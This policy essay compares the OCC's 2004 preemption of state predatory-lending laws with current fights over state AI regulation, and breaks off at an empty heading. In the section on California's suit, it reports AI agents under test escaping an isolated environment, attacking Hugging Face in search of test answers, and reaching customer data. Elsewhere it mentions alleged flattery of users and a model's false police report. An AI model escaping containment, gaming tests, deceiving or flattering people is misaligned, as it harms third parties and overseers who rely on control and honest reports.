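In the 1990s lenders began to make many more subprime mortgages, which are loans at higher interest rates to people with weak credit records. Some lenders added many fees to these loans, or lent more than the borrower could repay and counted on taking the house. Three loan terms caused particular trouble. A prepayment penalty is a fee for paying a loan off early, which makes it costly to get out of a bad one. A balloon payment is a large sum due at the end of the loan. Under negative amortisation, the monthly payments do not cover the interest,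 so the debt grows.

A 1994 federal law restricted such terms, but only on loans with extremely high rates or fees, about 1% of the subprime market. The law also let the Federal Reserve ban unfair practices on other mortgages, which the Fed did not do until 2008. North Carolina passed the first broad state law in 1999, and thirty states had laws on subprime lending by the end of 2007, according to *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (White, Reid and colleagues). *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) found that eight of these laws covered no more loans than the federal law did, and that legislators passed several of the eight to stop cities from going further.

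Georgia's law, which took effect in October 2002, was among the toughest. It limited fees, prepayment penalties and repeated refinancing that didn't benefit the borrower. Its most disputed clause made whoever bought a loan liable for the original lender's violations. Because lenders sold most of their mortgages, this exposed Wall Street investors to liability. Within a week Freddie Mac, which Congress created to buy mortgages, announced new limits on the Georgia loans it would accept, as Robinson (2002) reported in *Freddie Nixes Georgia High Cost Loans*. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's refused to rate securities containing loans subject to the law, according to *Georgia lending law now toothless* (2003) by ALTA, the title insurers' trade association. That March the legislature limited buyers' liability to high-cost loans, and the agency resumed its ratings, as National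 Mortgage News' *S&P will rate deals with Georgia loans* explains. Investors had therefore forced Georgia to weaken its law before any federal agency acted.

National City, a large national bank, then asked the OCC whether the amended law applied to it and its subsidiaries, which included the subprime lender First Franklin. That August, the OCC ruled in its *Preemption Determination and Order* (2003) that the law did not apply to them. The law contained a parity clause that gave state banks any exemption national banks received, so the Georgia Department of Banking and Finance announced that state banks were exempt too. Georgia's attorney general declined to challenge the order because he thought the state would lose, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Georgia AG Backs Down on OCC Preemption* (2003). Ten months after the law took effect, it applied mainly to independent mortgage companies.

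### The OCC's 2004 rules

In January 2004 the OCC extended this policy to every state. The first of its two rules, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), displaced state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's powers, including laws on loan terms, lending licences, escrow accounts, disclosures and advertising. State law on contracts, debt collection, property, taxes, crimes and injuries still applied if it affected banking only incidentally. The second rule, described in a bulletin to banks (OCC, 2004), barred state officials from using the courts to make national banks obey laws about their banking business. Both rules covered the banks' operating subsidiaries.

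In their place the OCC prohibited national banks from engaging in unfair and deceptive practices and from making consumer loans based mainly on the value of the collateral, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. These standards covered every consumer loan, not just high-cost ones, but they did not ban particular terms such as prepayment penalties. Their effect depended heavily on how strictly examiners applied them. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley objected in the NYU Law Review that the rules had made federal law "a de facto ceiling" for borrowers' protection.

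The OCC set out its case in *Preemption Final Rule Questions and Answers* (2004). It argued that banking had become a national business, and that following different rules in each state raised costs, which banks passed on to customers or avoided by withdrawing products. It also said that national banks had committed few abuses, which about 1,800 examiners could deal with bank by bank. The agency had a good answer to the argument that lending is a local matter: Georgia's own law prevented its cities from writing their own rules.

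About 2,600 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Banks supported it, and many wanted the OCC to declare that federal law occupied the whole field of real estate lending. The agency declined only because it thought the label "largely immaterial". State regulators, attorneys general and consumer groups opposed the rules. However, about 85% of the opposing comments came from estate agents and others in the property business, who were worried about a separate plan to let banks sell houses. Opponents were unlikely to win in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries* noted that judges then usually deferred to banking regulators in such disputes.

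### Why the OCC wanted national banks exempt

The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it charters, and larger banks pay more. Banks can change their charters, so the agency loses income when a large bank leaves and gains income when one joins. Exemption from state law was one of the main benefits it could offer banks. In 2002 John Hawke, then the comptroller, told the Wall Street Journal that he was "not the least bit ashamed to promote it".

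JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved from state to national charters in 2004. Arthur Wilmarth, a banking law professor and critic of the rules, told Congress that these two moves and a third bank's had raised the OCC's fee income by about 15%. JPMorgan had another reason to switch. It merged that year with Bank One, which already had a national charter. Studies have found that mergers explain most recent charter changes.

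Other regulators have the same incentive. State banking departments also depend heavily on fees, and they have been more lenient than federal regulators in ordinary bank supervision. One study found that federal examiners downgraded banks' safety ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. The OCC also had a federal rival, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had exempted its savings institutions from state lending laws in 1996. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, left the OCC for that agency in 2007. Fee funding probably made the OCC keen to preempt state laws, but the OCC was not the most lenient regulator available.

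### What happened to loan defaults

The OCC's 2004 rules created a natural experiment. They exempted national banks from state lending laws but not independent mortgage companies, and they changed little in states without strong laws. Lending standards were falling everywhere in 2004, so a rise in bad loans at national banks after the rules would not by itself show that the rules caused it. The rules are a likely cause if national banks' loans in states with strong laws worsened more than those of independent mortgage companies in the same states and of lenders in other states.

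Ding and colleagues studied about 1.1 million nonprime mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and then sold to investors. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and they adjusted for credit scores, debts, house prices and unemployment.

1. Before the rules, the odds of default on a national bank's loan in a strong-law state were 0.65 times those on a national bank's loan in a state without such a law.
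2. For loans made in 2004 after the rules, the figure was 0.86, an increase by a factor of 1.32.
3. Against the same benchmark, the figure for independent companies in strong-law states rose from 1.00 to 1.11, by a factor of 1.10. This stands for the general decline in the market.
4. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so the odds of default rose about 20% more at national banks than the market trend would explain.

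The same calculation gives these results for each type of loan. A figure above 1 means that national banks' loans worsened more than their competitors' loans.

| Type of loan | Made in 2004, after the rules | Made in 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Fixed-rate home purchase | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Adjustable-rate home purchase | 0.77 | 0.69 |

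Ding and colleagues concluded that preemption had weakened lending standards, but only the first row clearly supports this. They had expected the strongest effect in refinancing, where state laws were stricter; North Carolina's law did not cover home purchases. That explains the last two rows, but not why they found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing. They give no margin of error for these ratios.

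The figures on risky loan terms are also less decisive than they look. Among national banks' fixed-rate refinancing loans in strong-law states, the share with at least one risky feature, such as a prepayment penalty or a balloon payment, rose from 11% before the rules to 29% in 2005 and 2006. In the other states it rose from 28% to 45%. The proportional increase was much larger where the rules preempted strong laws, but both shares rose by about 18 percentage points.

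The sample leaves out loans that were repaid or foreclosed before December 2006. A programme for state attorneys general, who were parties to the dispute, had paid for the team's previous study, according to Columbia Law School's *Anti-Predatory Lending Laws Lead to Fewer Foreclosures*.

### What happened to risky lending

*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) provides stronger evidence. It uses about 7 million loans, roughly half from states with strong laws, and compares national banks with other lenders in the same county in the same month, so a local housing boom would have affected both.

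After the 2004 rules, the share of loans with a prepayment penalty rose about 15 percentage points more at national banks than at other lenders. This was a large change, since only about 30% of all the loans had such a penalty. The penalties also lasted about four months longer. Interest-only loans, which the state laws did not restrict, became less common at national banks relative to other lenders. This pattern fits preemption better than a general taste for risk. The two groups had shown no difference in trend before the rules. When Di Maggio and colleagues added states without strong laws as a second comparison, the effect on prepayment penalties shrank but remained statistically significant.

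They also found that the rules affected lenders that were not exempt. In counties where national banks already had a large share of the market, their competitors made more adjustable-rate loans, interest-only loans, and loans with deferred repayment, all of which state law still allowed. The competitors' complex mortgages there were also about 5% more likely to default. *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), the published version of the study, reports that competitors attracted borrowers with low introductory rates.

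This finding complicates the earlier study by Ding and colleagues, which used independent mortgage companies to represent what would have happened without preemption. If preemption also pushed those companies into riskier lending, the comparison understates its effect.

Preemption also brought benefits, at least for a while. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) found that preemption increased annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006, and that house prices and local employment grew faster as a result. Delinquencies fell during the boom and rose in the bust. A regulator reviewing the loans in 2005 could reasonably have thought the policy was working.

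These comparisons show what exempt lenders did differently from other lenders. They cannot show how much preemption contributed to the national crisis, because they leave out anything that affected all lenders at once. They also cannot show why the OCC acted. States did not adopt strong laws at random, which could bias the results, though comparing lenders within a county removes much of that bias.

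### How much of the crisis was due to national banks?

John Dugan, who succeeded Hawke as comptroller, argued that preemption could not have caused the crisis because national banks and their subsidiaries made only about a tenth of subprime mortgages in 2006. Most of the worst loans came from independent companies, which the states were free to regulate. Ding and colleagues found that independent companies' loans defaulted more often than national banks' loans in every category, before and after the rules.

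Critics use other figures. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending*, a summary by an advocacy group, puts national banks' share of the subprime market in strong-law states at 9% in 2004 and 20% in 2007. Ding and colleagues report that the share of high-cost loans exempt from state law in those states rose from 16% to 46% over the same years, counting savings institutions as well as national banks. Part of this increase is misleading, because independent subprime lenders were going out of business in 2007, which raised everyone else's share. Some of the increase also came from national banks buying independent lenders, which freed those companies from state law.

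Dugan is right about the scale of the crisis. Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that preemption directly explains about 10% of the growth in loans with risky features, a modest share of a very large problem. Its effect on competitors would add to that share. But the states' failure to control independent lenders does not justify removing their power over national banks.

### The Supreme Court and Congress respond

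In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court first sided with the banks, holding five to three that Michigan could not require a national bank's mortgage subsidiary to register with the state or submit to its inspections. Michigan had argued that the subsidiary was an ordinary state-chartered company.

Two years later the Court restored part of the states' enforcement power. In 2005 Spitzer, still New York's attorney general, had asked several national banks for lending records because federal data showed that Black and Hispanic borrowers were more likely than white borrowers to have high-interest loans. The OCC and a banking association sued to stop him. Both sides agreed that New York's fair-lending law applied to the banks, but the OCC claimed that only it could enforce that law. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Court ruled 5–4 against the OCC. Justice Antonin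 Scalia wrote that the OCC's rule left state law in place but took away the states' power to enforce it.

The decision was based on the difference between supervising a bank and prosecuting it. A state may not inspect a national bank's books at will or issue its own subpoenas for them, but it may sue the bank and obtain documents as any other litigant would. A month later Illinois sued Wells Fargo over discriminatory lending, and in 2012 the bank agreed to pay $175 million in a settlement with the Justice Department that also resolved the state's case.

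Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A state consumer finance law now gives way to a national bank's powers only if one of these conditions applies:

- it discriminates against national banks compared with the state's own banks;
- it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's exercise of its powers, a test that Congress took from a 1996 Supreme Court case, *Barnett Bank v. Nelson*;
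- another federal law preempts it.

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the OCC to judge state laws case by case and to have substantial evidence for its decisions, and courts may give those decisions only as much weight as their reasoning deserves. The Act also ended the exemption from state law for national banks' subsidiaries, which overturned *Watters*, and abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. It required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can repay, and it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose rules set a minimum that states can exceed.

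In 2011 the OCC deleted the words "obstruct, impair, or condition" but kept nearly all of its list of displaced state laws. The Treasury Department's chief lawyer had objected that the draft did not follow the new Act.

The new test reached the Supreme Court in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). New York requires lenders to pay at least 2% interest on escrow accounts, where borrowers deposit money for property taxes and insurance, but Bank of America paid Alex Cantero none. An appeals court ruled for the bank, reasoning that states may not control a federal banking power, however small the burden. The justices unanimously set that ruling aside and held that judges must assess how much a state law interferes in practice, comparing it with the laws in earlier cases. The Court did not decide whether federal law preempts New York's.

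Borrowers did better in the appeals courts after that. In 2025 the First Circuit revived a suit over Rhode Island's escrow law, and the Ninth Circuit again ruled that California's escrow law applied to a national bank. In December 2025 the OCC proposed to declare New York's law and similar laws in about a dozen states preempted, and to write into its regulations that national banks may decide for themselves whether to pay interest on escrow accounts. Dodd-Frank had thus forced the agency to argue over one kind of law at a time, but the agency still favored preemption.

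### Was the OCC captured?

National City's request led to the Georgia order. *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012) describes an organised attack by lenders on state and local laws, with preemption as one of their main methods. The policy moved in the direction the banks wanted, and borrowers lost protections as a result.

Presidential control explains less here than at the FCC, the FDA or NHTSA. The Bush administration favoured preemption, but Hawke was a Clinton appointee, and the savings regulator had issued its own exemption under Clinton. In 2011 the OCC kept its position over the objections of a Democratic president's Treasury. An agency that holds the same view when the party in power changes may have its own interest in that view, and the fees the OCC collects from national banks give it one.

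The OCC's better defence against the charge of capture is that it sincerely believed federal law preempted the state laws. Congress created national banks during the Civil War partly to operate free of state interference, and OCC lawyers had long read the law that way. A regulator competing for charters might also offer favours without any pressure from the banks, which would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Still, the evidence of capture is stronger here than in the earlier cases. It fits weak capture, because federal examiners still kept national banks' loans safer than those of independent companies, but borrowers in states with strong laws were less protected than if the OCC had left state law alone.

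### Answers to the five questions

1. **What federal law displaced.** The 2004 rules removed state lending rules and state enforcement for national banks and their subsidiaries. The OCC replaced them with a general standard on repayment and with supervision that the public could not see. In practice the federal rules were a ceiling.
2. **Evidence of capture.** It is the strongest so far. The OCC earned fees from the banks it exempted, acted at the request of one of them, and kept to its policy under presidents of both parties. A sincere belief in national banking remains a plausible explanation.
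3. **Who found the harm.** The states did, as their laws from 1999 onwards show. State officials also won settlements of up to $484 million from Household in 2002 and $325 million from Ameriquest in 2006, though neither was a national bank. The OCC cited more than $300 million in refunds that it had obtained for customers, but most of this came from a credit-card case that San Francisco's district attorney had begun investigating first.
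4. **What the remaining state powers achieved.** Between 2004 and 2009 they achieved little against national banks. Most state officials interviewed by GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought that the rules had limited what they could do for consumers, although some still had good relations with the banks. After *Cuomo* the states could sue again, and in 2012 attorneys general from 49 states joined a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers over foreclosure abuses.
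5. **How it ended.** The Court restored state lawsuits in 2009, and Congress narrowed preemption in 2010, after millions of foreclosures had begun. The dispute over escrow interest shows that the OCC still reads its power broadly.

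## State AI laws and how states have enforced them

States passed broad laws against predatory lending about a decade before Congress did, and they have moved first on AI too. Congress has passed no general AI law, so most American rules written specifically for AI are state rules, and preemption would remove them. State officials have also used older consumer protection laws against AI companies, and their biggest cases so far are based on those laws.

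### What states have passed

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states had passed by July 2025, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025). Legislators introduced even more bills in 2026, Republicans among them, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that June. The main types are:

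- limits on how chatbots may interact with people, especially children;
- rules for automated decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters;
- disclosure rules, such as a California law that makes developers of generative AI describe their training data;
- bans on particular uses, such as making sexual images of children;
- safety and transparency duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

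Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of the last type, but these laws are central to the preemption debate because they apply to the largest AI companies.

### The three laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its legislature passed almost unanimously. All three laws address catastrophic risk. California defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

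A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses such risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether a model is safe enough to use. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a serious loss of control over a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the details.

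| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| What they publish | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same |
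| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the financial services department can write rules | Attorney general |

California and Illinois also protect employees who report a serious danger, and require large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

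California's legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version required independent audits starting in 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but the final version requires none. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm.

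All of these changes favoured the companies, but that alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much tougher bill in 2024, so the sponsors had their own reasons to compromise. The industry was also divided. Anthropic praised the bill, OpenAI and Meta saw some merit in it without endorsing it, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Other states were also free to go further if California's legislature had conceded too much, and less than a year later Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped.

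### Colorado and Texas

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. It covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. The law required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it also required the businesses to assess the risks. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but publicly expressed misgivings, and the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

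In 2026, Colorado replaced the law with Senate Bill 189 after a federal challenge. The new law drops the duty of care and relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision and giving them ways to contest the result. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, calls the new law less onerous and more business-friendly. A state can therefore correct a burdensome law itself, although the federal challenge makes it hard to tell how freely Colorado did so.

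The Texas law, in force since January 2026, began as a bill much like Colorado's but ended up far narrower. It bans developing or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, including unlawful discrimination and the production of sexual images of children. Unequal results alone do not prove intent to discriminate. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem.

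### How far the frontier laws check anyone

Under SB 53, a company is liable if it fails to publish the required documents, makes a false statement or breaks its own safety framework. The company writes that framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising very little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a bare document that describes its precautions in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more.

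The public also learns little from the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027. The state will know more than it did, but journalists and rival companies will have little evidence of whether it is acting on the reports.

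Illinois's audits are more ambitious, but its government may not be able to make them work. The law requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". It does not authorise any state agency to write more detailed rules, and nobody has settled what a good audit of a frontier developer involves. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient, restrained only by the uncertain threat of lawsuits. The OCC had a similar incentive to be lenient when it competed for banks that could choose another regulator.

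New York's financial services department can write rules, so it could in principle demand better frameworks. Bullock thinks the state laws were worth passing, but doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could. This is the strongest argument for federal regulation of frontier AI.

### What attorneys general have done

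State attorneys general began by enforcing general laws against smaller companies. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims that included unfair automated lending decisions. The next month Texas began investigating Meta and Character.AI, a chatbot company, for presenting chatbots to children as a source of mental health support. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026.

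In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate suits in their own courts. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to agree with users and simulate compassion so that people trust it and keep talking to it. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks.

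Eight states have sued OpenAI over alleged safety risks in ChatGPT, all relying on consumer protection law. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also ask the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they share human values. OpenAI says it has added parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

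Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although a Republican president has been urging Congress to displace state AI laws. Far more attorneys general, 42, sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children. Such cases can end in large settlements. Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states sued OpenAI, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

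### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case concerns how OpenAI tests its models. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test's answers and found that they had reached five customer datasets.

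State officials responded quickly. By early August, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. California announced its investigation in September, and on November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

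California Attorney General Bonta argues in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in an insecure environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

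The complaint relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta uses it to argue that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on the internet. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, give up any profits from them and repay money it obtained improperly.

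The fines may matter less. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted only the 80 or so incidents in which Bonta says OpenAI lost control of its agents, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. They would owe far more if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled.

SB 53 allows penalties up to 400 times larger per violation, yet Bonta did not name it as a basis for the suit. One possible reason is that SB 53 treats several kinds of incident as critical only if they cause death, injury or other specified harm, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. If so, a law written for frontier AI did not cover the best-known frontier AI accident of its first year, though a general law on business practices may.

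During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta still accuses the company of obstruction. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A state can compel an unwilling company to disclose some information, but it may have to sue to get the rest.

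OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He also said that the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). His point about other laboratories has some support, as four days earlier Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups had used the same Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI. They allege, for example, that an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

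The courts had not ruled on either suit by early December 2026. A federal law that displaced only AI-specific state laws would not, on its face, bar either suit. OpenAI could still argue that California was using a general law to regulate how companies develop models, and a judge might agree.

### Is there a patchwork?

The main complaint about state AI laws is that companies must follow a patchwork of differing rules. Reason magazine quotes Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, who expects the patchwork to impose "substantial costs" without protecting consumers, but the article gives no figures for those costs. It adds that large companies can afford lawyers to handle the differing rules while start-ups cannot, and suggests that this is why Anthropic has asked for regulation. This argument applies Stigler's theory to the states, treating them as the captured regulators.

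The complaint is weak for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead see an "emerging patchwork", but the differences they have in mind are mostly in strictness, and no state forbids what another requires. A company that reports incidents by the shortest deadline and pays for the Illinois audit would meet most of its duties in all three states. None of the laws dictates how to train a model, so Frazier's objection doesn't apply to them. Few start-ups train models large enough to be covered.

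The complaint is stronger for laws on automated decisions, which reach many ordinary businesses. In 2024 California's privacy agency estimated that its proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency later narrowed the rules. The estimate covered more than AI and only one state, so it does not measure the cost of complying with several states at once, but it does show that a single large state can impose substantial costs. Colorado's retreat is further evidence of this.

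Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, defends the variety of state AI laws in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He argues that AI raises too many different problems, from privacy to unemployment to human extinction, for one body to handle, and that independent regulators working at the same time will have different ideas and cover more ground. He considers the compliance costs a "rounding error" for frontier developers and has seen no systematic evidence that state laws have slowed innovation. But nobody seems to have looked very hard for such evidence, so its absence proves little.

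The enforcement record gives Weinberg's argument some support. The eight states that sued in October did so over harm to ChatGPT's users, while California focused on the risks of testing. A single agency with limited staff might have pursued only one of these. The frontier laws support the argument less, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's. Similar state laws weaken the complaint about a patchwork of laws, but they also reduce what the public gains from having several.

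State legislators accept the argument for uniformity within their own states. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois has reserved AI regulation to the state. Weinberg would instead set minimum federal standards for dangers that cross borders, such as threats to national security, and let states go further.

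## Attempts to block state AI laws without a federal replacement

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate rejected a ban on states enforcing AI laws. Governors had not yet signed any of the three state laws on frontier developers, and those laws would probably have been unenforceable for years if the Senate had approved the ban. Republican leaders tried again that autumn, and in December President Trump turned to an executive order.

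### The 2025 moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the ban, known as the moratorium, in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" in interstate commerce. Bullock (2025) writes in *AI Federalism* that lawyers disputed the ban's scope, but that it would have covered virtually any rule written for AI. Senators later added a clear exception for "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like everything else.

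Supporters put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes, and Republicans held only 53 seats. Everything in a reconciliation bill has to concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal funding. States would have had to accept it to receive a share of $500 million in new funds for the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) Program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them.

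Cruz also renamed the ban a "temporary pause". In late June he agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on subjects such as child safety, provided that they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn dropped the deal about a day later and offered an amendment to remove the ban. The amendment passed 99 to 1.

That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for the amendment after the deal collapsed. But the opposition was broad, and forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the House version. The industry was divided. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for the ban, while Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed it.

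### The airline precedent

Congress has previously barred state rules without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended most federal control of fares and routes and stopped the states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Congress had decided to rely on competition, which state price controls would have undermined.

The moratorium differed from the 1978 Act mainly in its breadth. Bullock points out that the Act left most state laws about aviation alone, including those on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots. An equivalent moratorium for aviation would have displaced nearly every state law that mentioned aircraft. Congress also knew what regulation it was ending in 1978, because a federal board had been setting fares for forty years. It kept federal safety regulation, since competition can hold down fares but is a poor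 substitute for inspecting planes. The AI moratorium would have displaced state safety rules when no federal ones existed. For medical devices, by contrast, Congress barred additional state requirements as part of a detailed federal scheme.

Bullock uses electricity to show why dividing regulatory authority early and permanently tends to go wrong. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of wholesale sales across state lines but left retail sales to the states. If Congress had barred state electricity laws in the 1880s, the federal government would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

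Writing in November 2025, Bullock found that the state AI laws then in force placed no significant burden on companies. He does accept some of the reasonable arguments for moving faster with AI. A polarised Congress may not manage to pass a long series of narrow laws, and a bad early rule can be hard to undo.

The moratorium also does not fit well with critics' fear that companies will come to control a single federal regulator, because it would not have created one. It is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules removed. Lobbying for the moratorium shows the intent that their standard requires, but it does not show that the lobbying produced the moratorium, which also suited the administration's general hostility to regulation.

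### The defence bill

By November 2025 Republican leaders were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Trump also called for "one Federal Standard". Supporters had still not published a text when Bullock's essay appeared on November 24.

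The attempt failed within weeks. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that the defence bill was the wrong place for it, and the final text, released on December 7, left it out. Bullock had expected this because, outside a budget bill, Republicans needed the votes of seven Democratic senators, and he thought they could win those votes only by offering some real federal AI policy in exchange.

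### What an executive order can do

Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text.

The order could not itself displace any state law. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes precedence over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it can override state law only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president power over the subject. No statute gives the president power over state AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order's drafters seem to have understood this too, because they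 told agencies to use existing powers and stay within "applicable law".

Most of the agencies were late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in April that three of the steps due on March 11 had not appeared. A June 22 commentary from the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) found all three still missing.

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
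| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Missing on June 22 |
| Notice on broadband money | March 11 | Missing on June 22 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list in June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11 | Proposed on July 1, and still a proposal in late November |
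| Recommendation to Congress | None | Published on March 20 |

### The Justice Department and xAI

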